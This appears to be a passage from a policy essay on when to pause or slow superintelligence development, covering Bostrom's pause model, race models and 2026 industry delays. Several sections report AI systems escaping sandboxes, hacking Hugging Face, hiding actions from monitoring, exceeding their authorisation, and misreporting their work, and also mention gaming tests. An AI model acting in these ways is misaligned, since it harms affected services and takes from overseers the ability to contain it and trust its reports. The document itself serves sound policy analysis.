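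Faster growth can also reduce existential risk, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with Philip Trammell. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes the 2020 version as arguing that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing such a catastrophe. As people grow richer, they value safety more relative to consumption, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth could therefore bring a safer period sooner, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

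Suppose that at the present pace the world faces a state risk of 0.5 per cent a year for 20 years and 1 per cent a year for the next 40, and is then rich enough to be safe. The total risk is 39 per cent. If growth and safety spending both happen twice as fast, the world goes through the same stages in half the time, and the total falls to 22 per cent. The risk over the first 20 years rises from 10 to 14 per cent, because the world reaches the more dangerous stage sooner. Someone who looked only at those 20 years would wrongly conclude that faster growth was making humanity less safe.

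The result depends on the danger accumulating with time. If the danger comes from inventions, each with its own transition risk, doubling the pace of invention fits the same inventions into half the time and leaves the total risk at 39 per cent. The total may even rise if people have less time to prepare for each one. This is why Bostrom's universal accelerator, which speeds up the dangers along with everything else, leaves the total risk unchanged, while faster growth lowers it when the danger per year is fixed.

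Faster growth also has to lead to more spending on safety. A government that becomes richer but spends the money on new weapons would lengthen the time of perils or make it worse. Even if safety spending rises, the work has to be of a kind that money can speed up. For example, doubling researchers' budget won't shorten the fifteen years they need to find out whether a safeguard lasts that long.

An argument for economic growth in general also does not justify speeding up a particular technology that supplies the growth. If AI doubled the rate of growth and carried no danger of its own, humanity would escape other dangers faster, and the total risk in the example would fall from 39 to 22 per cent. If introducing AI also brought a transition risk of 25 per cent, humanity would have to survive both risks, and the total would be about 42 per cent. Introducing AI lowers the total risk only if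 the transition risk is below about 22 per cent, and even then, waiting for a safer version might be better than introducing it now.

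## Going fast in one phase and slowly in another

Suppose a government wants superintelligence in general use by 2040. Its engineers could finish the system in 2040 and launch it at once, or finish it in 2038 and study it for two years before launching it. These plans are identical in a model with a single launch date, although the second may be much safer.

A month of delay has a different value at each stage. Before the system exists, researchers can use the month to develop theories and study weaker systems. Between its creation and its deployment, they can study the system itself. While it spreads, people can see what happens to the first users before everyone else depends on it.

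### A burst of safety progress

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers can deploy the system, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. He thinks people have more control over Phase 2, because technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine how long Phase 1 lasts, while a few company leaders or policy-makers may be able to choose the length of the pause.

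Bostrom assumes moderate safety progress in Phase 1, because researchers don't yet know exactly what they will have to make safe. Once the system exists, progress speeds up because they can run it under controlled conditions, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and use it to help with the safety work. He calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first. The table below shows the rates in one of his eight scenarios, and the last column follows from them.

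| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Fall from one month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, before the system exists | 5 years | 10% | 0.9% |
| Phase 2a, first study of the system | 3.6 months | 70% | 9.5% |
| Phase 2b, continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% |
| Phase 2c, moderate progress | 5 years | 10% | 0.9% |
| Phase 2d, slow fundamental research | No end | 2% | 0.2% |

Each percentage applies to the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, Phase 1 reduces it to about 30 per cent. The first 3.6 months of the pause reduce it to 21 per cent, and the next year to 15 per cent. Five more years would reduce it only to 9 per cent. Bostrom's best pause is 1.3 years in this case, 3.6 months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and three years if it starts at 80 per cent. These pauses are short partly because he counts only people now alive.

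The recommended pause lengths are less precise than they look. Across the eight scenarios and seven starting risks, Bostrom recommends a pause in 44 cases, and in 32 of them the pause ends exactly when one of his phases ends. The benefit of waiting drops suddenly at those points because he drew the boundaries there. If fast progress lasted two years instead of one, many of the recommended pauses would probably be longer.

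### Why hurrying first can help

Reaching the capability early leaves time for a pause before a given launch date. With the rates above and a starting risk of 50 per cent, four plans compare as follows.

| Plan | System exists | Launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hurry and no pause | Year 5 | Year 5 | 29.5% |
| Finish 1.3 years early, then pause | Year 3.7 | Year 5 | 17.7% |
| Finish at once, then pause | Year 0 | Year 5 | 17.7% |
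| No hurry, then pause | Year 5 | Year 6.3 | 15.4% |

Finishing 1.3 years early lowers the risk by 12 percentage points without changing the launch date. Finishing even earlier doesn't lower it further, because the extra time falls in Phase 2c, when progress is no faster than in Phase 1. Taking the full five years and then pausing anyway is the safest of the four plans. Hurrying therefore makes people safer only if they would otherwise skip the pause, or if a later launch would expose them to enough other danger.

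Bostrom's own case for hurrying depends more on the benefits of an early launch. In his model, if the starting risk is 20 per cent and a planner can choose the length of both phases, the best plan is to skip Phase 1 and pause for 1.3 years. If the planner can't shorten Phase 1, the best plan is to wait out the five years and then pause for 3.6 months. By his rates, the launch risk is about 10.5 per cent under the first plan and 8.2 per cent under the second, but the first brings the launch forward by four years. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would accept the extra launch risk if other dangers amounted to more than about 0.6 per cent a year. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the evidence is better for pausing in Phase 2 than for hurrying through Phase 1.

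The pause may come at a dangerous time. Bostrom thinks systems close to superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. If the yearly death rate doubled when Phase 2 began, the best pause for a starting risk of 80 per cent would shorten from 3 years to 1.3 years.

### Letting test results set the date

Developers won't know the true risk when the system first exists, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also has a model in which they can test for it. The starting risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Developers run a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of failing each test.

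Before any test, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 50 per cent. If developers tested the system immediately, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20 per cent and a failure would raise it to about 80. Because one result can change the estimate this much, it makes little sense to choose a launch date before seeing it. Bostrom's best plan is a rule for deciding, after each result, whether to launch or keep working.

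In this scenario, under the rule, a system with a starting risk of 1 per cent launches after about five months on average, and one with a starting risk of 99 per cent after more than five and a half years. A fixed launch date would delay both equally. Testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another scenario, where the system already exists at the start, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. The planner still gains, because people no longer wait years for systems that keep passing tests.

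These tests are weak because a system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 per cent risk passes eight times in ten, so a few passes hardly distinguish them. Tests also become rarer as safety work slows, from about one every two months in Phase 2a to about one every two years in Phase 2c. The model also relies on the assumption that dangerous systems fail more often. If a system could recognise a test and behave well only during tests, passing would be poor evidence of safety. As Bostrom notes, testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

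### What researchers learn from a finished system

Bostrom assumes the safety windfall without offering measurements to support it. The assumption also fits awkwardly with his earlier view that safety work would depend mostly on theory.

Recent experience gives the assumption some support. OpenAI found that one of its new systems often kept looking for ways around the limits of its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Earlier systems had stopped and returned to the user. Researchers who had studied only the earlier systems could easily have missed this behavior.

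But weaker systems can also teach researchers a lot. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then built a test in which a system could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of trials, and the newer Astra in none. OpenAI had used what it learned from one generation to train and check the next, which is closer to Phase 1 research than to a sudden gain from a finished system. But within weeks, OpenAI withheld Astra's planned successor, partly because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised tasks. Developers may therefore have to repeat much of the safety work for each new system.

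Studying a dangerous system is also risky. Bostrom's launch risk arises only when developers deploy the system, but the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. A pause helps humanity survive only while it removes more risk than the laboratory work adds. With the rates above and a launch risk of 30 per cent when the pause begins, researchers could at first tolerate a laboratory risk of about 4 per cent a month. That limit would fall to about 7 per cent a year after Phase 2a and about 2 per cent a year after Phase 2b. Laboratory accidents are therefore a stronger objection to a long period of study than to the first few months. Developers could avoid the danger by switching the system off, but they would then lose most of the windfall.

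### How a pause can do harm

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, several of which involve timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped. If campaigners predict disaster and none comes even though nobody paused, people may stop listening to them.

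A pause can also move the work instead of stopping it. Developers may continue in secret or in countries that cooperate less. A government might exempt national security, so that the military takes over from civilians and puts more effort into destructive uses, with less public oversight. Some countries that sign an agreement may cheat or accuse others of cheating. Badly written rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the serious risks.

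A pause that works too well could also be dangerous. Governments might become more authoritarian by building powerful systems to enforce it, or they might keep extending it so that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession and make people more hostile as they compete for limited resources. He acknowledges that even a failed campaign for a pause might increase funding for safety research.

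He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, but a late pause can be worth trying at a much higher risk of backfiring than an early one. Suppose the system is ready, the launch risk is 30 per cent, and a failed pause would hand the project to careless developers whose launch risk is 60 per cent. A 3.6-month pause in Phase 2a reduces the risk by about 9 percentage points if it works, so it is worth trying if the chance of failure is below about 23 per cent. Spending an extra 3.6 months in Phase 1 instead reduces it by only about 1 point, so that delay is worth trying only if the chance of failure is below about 3 per cent.

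Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but is more likely to become bureaucratic or shift work to the military. An international ban with good inspections might prevent that shift, but it is the most likely to become permanent, since work could not continue in any country. A government could instead allow deployment once a system met certain safety standards, which would resemble Bostrom's testing rule. He thinks this might be better in theory but that officials would struggle to define the standards precisely.

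### The overhang argument

One of Bostrom's objections has become a standard argument against pausing AI. If a pause stops developers from training more powerful systems, but engineers keep improving chips and algorithms, unused capacity builds up that developers can use all at once when the pause ends. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year. After a three-year pause, developers could move directly to a system trained with eight times as much computing power, without having seen the two intermediate systems they would otherwise have built. Bostrom adds that people would have less chance to adapt to weaker AI. In an extreme case, the pause might last until anyone could run superintelligence on an ordinary computer, and no government could control it.

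Several replies weaken the argument. A pause may slow the growth of computing power, since companies have less reason to buy chips that they can't use for training. If the growth rate halved, developers could use 2.8 times as much computing power after a three-year pause, instead of 8 times as much. Regulators could also make developers return to the old trend in steps. If they allowed one doubling every four months, developers would catch up in a year and a half and could study each new system. Progress would still be three times as fast as usual during that time, so the steps would reduce the problem but not remove it.

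An overhang is also much smaller after a short pause. In 3.6 months, the available computing power would grow by only 23 per cent. The argument therefore applies more to long moratoriums in Phase 1 than to the brief pause that Bostrom favours.

The argument also gives some reason not to hurry through Phase 1. A sudden jump is dangerous partly because developers and the public lose the chance to learn from intermediate systems, and racing through those systems to reach superintelligence sooner would also leave less time to learn from them. The argument is best seen as support for steady progress. How strong that support is depends on how much people learn from weaker systems and how much from having extra time.

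### Spreading a technology gradually

People can still control how quickly a technology spreads after its developer has launched it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

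Nobody in the model knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but people grow more optimistic with each year that passes without one. If μ is the probability that there will be a disaster, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, their belief changes by:

μ′ = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the economists' example, the probability of a disaster, μ, starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, people put the probability at about 8 per cent, and after 40 years at about 3 per cent. A sector should switch once the extra output is worth more than the expected harm, which depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to get stuck, and how much damage would follow. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, and adoption should start slowly and speed up as people become more confident.

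Acemoglu and Lensman also find that full adoption should sometimes take longer when the new technology improves faster. In their example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8 per cent, almost 60. According to their formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, and only the later, more dangerous sectors should wait longer.

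Waiting makes sense because damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. The economists discount future output and damage by 4 per cent a year. At that rate, damage that grows by 2.6 per cent a year for ever has a present value of about 71 times its initial yearly amount, and damage that grows by 3.8 per cent has a present value of 500 times that amount. This result depends heavily on the damage being permanent. If people could undo it after 20 years, the figures would be about 17 and 20, and faster growth would be a much weaker reason to wait.

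The example also assumes that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so society gives up little by waiting in the early years. If it started 20 per cent better, then under the formula the first sectors would adopt it after about 3 years instead of 18, but full adoption would come only about eight years sooner.

Companies tend to adopt new technology too quickly, and may adopt it in the wrong order, because they bear only part of the damage it can do. Suppose a disaster would do 2 units of damage in entertainment, all borne by entertainment companies, and 5 units in social media, of which social media companies would bear only 1. Social media would adopt first, although it is the more dangerous sector. Taxing both sectors equally would delay adoption without changing the order. A regulator could fix the order by taxing each sector separately, but it would need detailed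 knowledge of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from adopting until a set date and leaves low-damage sectors free to choose. They find that combining this rule with a general tax generally works better than either alone.

The model suits harms such as disinformation better than extinction, because it assumes that people survive the disaster and carry on producing. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume, mainly for simplicity, that people learn at the same rate however few of them use the technology. If people discover harms only through use, they would learn less from a very slow start and might do better to experiment in a few safe sectors. Ten years without a disaster from weak systems also provide little evidence about much stronger ones, so a regulator might need to reconsider after each large increase in capability.

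### OpenAI's delays in 2026

OpenAI delayed its most advanced systems at several stages in 2026. These delays show what a leading developer has been willing to stop, and for how long, though none of the systems was superintelligent.

| What OpenAI delayed | How long | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on systems meant for deployment | Two weeks | Creation |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Creation |
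| Access to Astra's advanced cyber-security abilities | In steps, starting with a few testers | Spread |
| Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable systems | 11 days from about 20 September | Creation and study |
| Release of GPT‑6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a successor on 17 November | Between creation and deployment |

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in this training after the Hugging Face attack, while engineers improved isolation and monitoring. The company held back its largest run for longer. Smaller runs continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported, so researchers could still study how the systems behaved. They could also accumulate ideas, but two weeks is far too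 short to create much of an overhang.

When OpenAI prepared to release Astra in September, it planned to give the system's advanced cyber-security abilities to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later. This is similar to Acemoglu and Lensman's restriction by sector, except that OpenAI restricted particular uses. OpenAI would also learn from the first users, and Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not include this kind of learning.

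The September halt began after a research system exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the Internet. OpenAI stopped evaluations as well as training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. In Bostrom's terms, stopping evaluations gives up part of the windfall, because researchers can't learn from a system they aren't running. But OpenAI used the halt to have AI agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the Internet, according to a company statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, without Internet access.

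Even a short halt can therefore uncover serious problems, though these involved containing the systems, not what the systems tried to do. Outsiders can also do little to judge the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

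The decision on GPT‑6.1 Astra came closest to the pause that Bostrom recommends, because the system existed and OpenAI acted on test results. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. OpenAI said it cancelled the release because the model fell short in staying "within scope and authorization" and in telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company released GPT‑6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers got an improved version about two to seven weeks later than planned.

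All of these delays whose length is known were shorter than the 3.6 months of Bostrom's Phase 2a. He estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which might be enough for Phase 2a but not for the full 1.3 years. Promises to stop have also proved fragile. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had committed to pausing if its systems outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that commitment in February. OpenAI has shown that a leading company will stop for a few weeks after an alarming incident or a bad test result. Stopping for a year would be much harder if the system seemed to work and competitors were catching up.

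## What changes when several developers race

In one of Bostrom's main cases, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. A planner in charge of all AI development could pause for that long, but a developer whose rivals are three months behind can't, because a rival will launch after three months with whatever precautions it prefers. Every developer might want them all to wait, but each might do better still by hurrying while the others waited, so the plan that is best for all of them may be one that no developer can choose on its own.

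### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this problem, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

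A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Imagine that all the teams have chosen the same s, and one considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, and its chance of winning is 1/n. The team has no reason to change when the gain and the loss are equal:

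s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = min(1, μ/(ne))

The minimum is there because safety can't exceed 1. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own. More rivals make the equilibrium more dangerous because each team is less likely to be the one whose shortcuts cause the disaster, while a shortcut still improves its chance of winning by the same amount.

If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety. In a five-team race, they choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

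All five teams do worse if they all choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 1. Each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but its expected payoff is 0.24 instead of 0.60. Complete safety doesn't last, though. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.85 while the others stay at 1, its chance of winning rises from 20 to 35 per cent and its expected payoff rises to about 0.62. The other teams' expected payoffs fall to about 0.56, which gives them reason to cut too.

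The first cut in safety gains the team only 0.02, far less than the 0.36 that every team loses in the end, so an agreement wouldn't need severe penalties to deter the first cheat. It could also greatly reduce the risk even if one team broke it. If four of the five teams kept to complete safety and the fifth cheated in the way that suited it best, the chance of disaster would be about 5 per cent instead of 60. With enmity at its maximum of 1, the fifth team would cut its safety to 0.6, and the chance would be about 24 per cent instead of 80. But the other four would have to stay careful after they learned about the cheating, and real agreements often collapse at that point.

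### What makes a race safer

People might change three things in the formula: the number of teams, their enmity, and the importance of capability compared with shortcuts. The table starts from the five-team race.

| Change | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% |
| Five teams merge into three | 0.67 | 33% |
| Enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Capability range rises from 1 to 2 | 0.80 | 20% |
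| Enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 | 0.20 | 80% |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects. In their model, enmity is only how much more a team values winning than seeing someone else win, so a binding promise to share the profits would reduce it even between companies that detest each other.

When the capability range is large, skill determines who wins the race and developers gain little from shortcuts. Armstrong and colleagues think people can't do much to change the range, because the technology largely determines it, but they suggest steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. A funder could choose between technological paths on this basis years before any developer was close to winning.

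In the example, two teams choose complete safety, but they would accept a 17 per cent chance of disaster if their enmity were 0.6 instead of 0.5. The model also assumes that the teams judge the risk correctly, dislike each other equally and race only once. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for real companies, although the directions of the effects are easier to believe.

### When more information adds to the danger

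Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know more. With the same numbers as before, the chances of disaster are:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(ne − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams this is x/3, so even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.33, and weaker teams choose even lower levels.

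When everybody's capability is public, the best team always wins, but its lead over the second team limits how careful it can be. If the lead is Δ, the winner's safety level is Δ/e, again up to 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a leader that tried a safety level of 0.6 would be overtaken, because the second team could win by dropping to 0.4. That would give the second team a payoff of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. The leader is secure only once it drops to 0.4, where the second team would gain nothing by going lower. Leads tend to shrink as teams join, from an average of a third of the capability range with two teams to a sixth with five.

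A leader can therefore use its lead to be cautious, but it can use that lead only once. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, cites a post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. He thought the delay had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

In the model, the danger is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Once teams know their own capabilities, publishing them can lower or raise the danger. In the table, publishing lowers it for five teams from 72 to 67 per cent, but with a capability range of 3 instead of 1, publishing raises it from 17 to 33 per cent. Teams that know only their own capability gamble when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely when capability varies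 a lot. When all capabilities are public, the leader gambles whenever another team is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak.

Extra competitors can also lower the risk in one case. If teams know only their own capability and the range is 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend splitting teams up, since the new teams would remember what the others could do. They also warn that secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs.

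### Safety improvements that feed the race

Better safety technology may not help, because competitors may respond by taking more risks. To show this in the race model, let a discovery multiply the danger of every shortcut by k, so that the winner causes a disaster with probability k(1 − s). By the same reasoning as before, the teams now cut their precautions until the chance of a safe outcome is kμ/(ne), or until they have none left.

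For the five teams, a discovery that makes shortcuts a quarter less dangerous (k = 0.75) raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 70 per cent, although it would have fallen to 45 per cent if the teams had behaved as before. A discovery that halves the danger leads them to drop every precaution, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. A discovery has to remove more than 40 per cent of the danger to make disaster less likely.

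Reducing how much precautions slow development has the opposite effect. If the same precautions slow a team by half as much, the five teams choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. A monitoring system that doesn't slow training is one example. A better way to limit damage after an accident is closer to the first kind of improvement, and does the most good when a regulator sets the precautions so that developers can't cut them to go faster.

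*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, studies races between states. It finds that making a technology safer can lead rivals to compete harder for it, which can offset the gain in safety. Funders of safety research therefore need to ask whether a result will make developers more careful or only more confident.

### Whether the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma

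Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI companies increasingly expect to need a slowdown, but each would lose too much by slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other side does. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to build superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state should prefer to hold back as long as its rival does too. They think such a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy.

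The dilemma the states face depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose each gets 70 points if both hold back. A state that wins the race gets 100 and its rival gets 20, but a disaster leaves both with nothing. If a lone racer has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 90 points on average, so each state wants to race even if it trusts the other to hold back. If the chance is 40 per cent, racing alone is worth only 60, so a state that trusts its rival will hold back.

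Trust still matters in the more dangerous case. If both states race and cut more corners, the chance of disaster might be 60 per cent. With an even chance of winning, each state would then expect 24 points. A state that held back while the other raced would expect only 12. A state should therefore hold back only if it is at least 55 per cent confident that the other will too. Inspections could provide that confidence without either side having to punish the other.

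Evidence of danger can thus change what the rivals want, which the levers in the race model don't do. But both sides have to believe the evidence. A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent will keep racing however good the inspections are, unless it also faces a penalty.

### When one mistaken developer is enough

Because of the unilateralist's curse, restraint can fail even among people who all want the same good outcome. For example, ten laboratories might each estimate the value of a technology whose true value is −1, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each laboratory has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the technology for a good one, but the chance that at least one does so is 82 per cent.

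In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that actors in this position give weight to the others' judgement instead of relying on their own. If the ten laboratories averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of a mistake would fall below 0.1 per cent, assuming their errors were independent. Averaging would help much less if all ten relied on the same flawed study.

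Sandberg puts more hope in speeding up protections than in bans, partly because a protective project needs only one willing funder. He expects somebody to eventually develop "lightweight" deadly technologies, which need little equipment, even if they are illegal.

An agreement that needs every signature has a similar weakness. If a treaty would be worth +1 to the world and any of ten governments can block it, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again 82 per cent. A treaty that takes effect once most developers are covered avoids this problem. It would leave some developers free to race, but judging by the race model, covering four out of five could still remove most of the danger.

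### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included chief executives and chief scientists. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

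The letter called for the ability to slow down, but did not yet call for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises its argument as being that no single company or country can slow things down alone. The letter was also rather vague, and Fortune (2026) suggests that its wording may reflect the regulatory climate, since the government had recently restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

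In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to slow the improvement of AI. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of AI agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the Internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

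Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check its promises and examine training as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The second step may need new law, because competitors who agree to slow down could break antitrust rules. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He also suggests checkpoints. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developers would need evidence of particular safety properties before taking it further.

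Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's argument for waiting to slow down until there is something worth studying.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would have a developer pause some of its work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause related work too, which would prevent rivals from overtaking the developer that found the problem. But a company's announcement of a failure would also make its competitors pause, so they would want to be sure that the failure was real.

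### The objections

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown two days after Amodei's essay. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins, and that he called the people asking for restraint a negative force. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) attributes his position to a belief that American technological leadership is essential to national security, which makes slowing down look strategically dangerous.

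This is a serious objection to slowing down alone, especially if the next developer would be less careful. It is a much weaker objection to a limit that binds every developer. If the winner really takes everything, enmity in the race model is at its maximum, where an unrestricted race is most dangerous and such a limit is most beneficial.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to his company's delay of a model. Other companies have delayed models too, but mostly by weeks, and a company level with its rivals would fall behind if it delayed for longer.

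In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit on speed tends to keep companies in their current positions, so the leader has the most to gain from it. The leader's advantage is a good reason for somebody else to write the rules, though it isn't evidence against the limit itself. It also helps explain why companies further behind might refuse to join.

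### Checking that developers comply

Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October Anthropic began testing the idea with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

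Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. CNA cites experts who still doubt the evaluators' independence, because the companies choose who evaluates them.

The first results show that it is hard to keep competition from interfering with verification. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

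The race model partly supports Anthropic's reason, because knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. But rivals mainly need to know whether a company has kept its promises, and an evaluator can often report that without revealing how capable the company's models are. This is hardest when the promise is about speed. Nobody can confirm that a company is limiting AI's contribution to its research without measuring that contribution, and competitors would like to know the result.

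Governments would want evidence they can gather without a company's invitation. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests physical inspections, chips that report their location, and matched reductions in computing power. He recalls that when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear bombers, they sawed the planes in half and left the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. Rivals could destroy equal numbers of AI chips in the same way. Ord thinks many people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day on the question.

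Counting chips is easier than checking what people do with them, so these methods suit a limit on total computing power better than a rule about how companies use a particular model. They also don't address what happens when a limit ends. Ord acknowledges that a moratorium could leave many developers crowded just below the permitted level. By the race model's reasoning, the leader would have almost no lead to use for safety work when the race resumed. Ord adds that a long moratorium might become normal and discourage investment, which would make it easier to maintain.

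### What had followed by December

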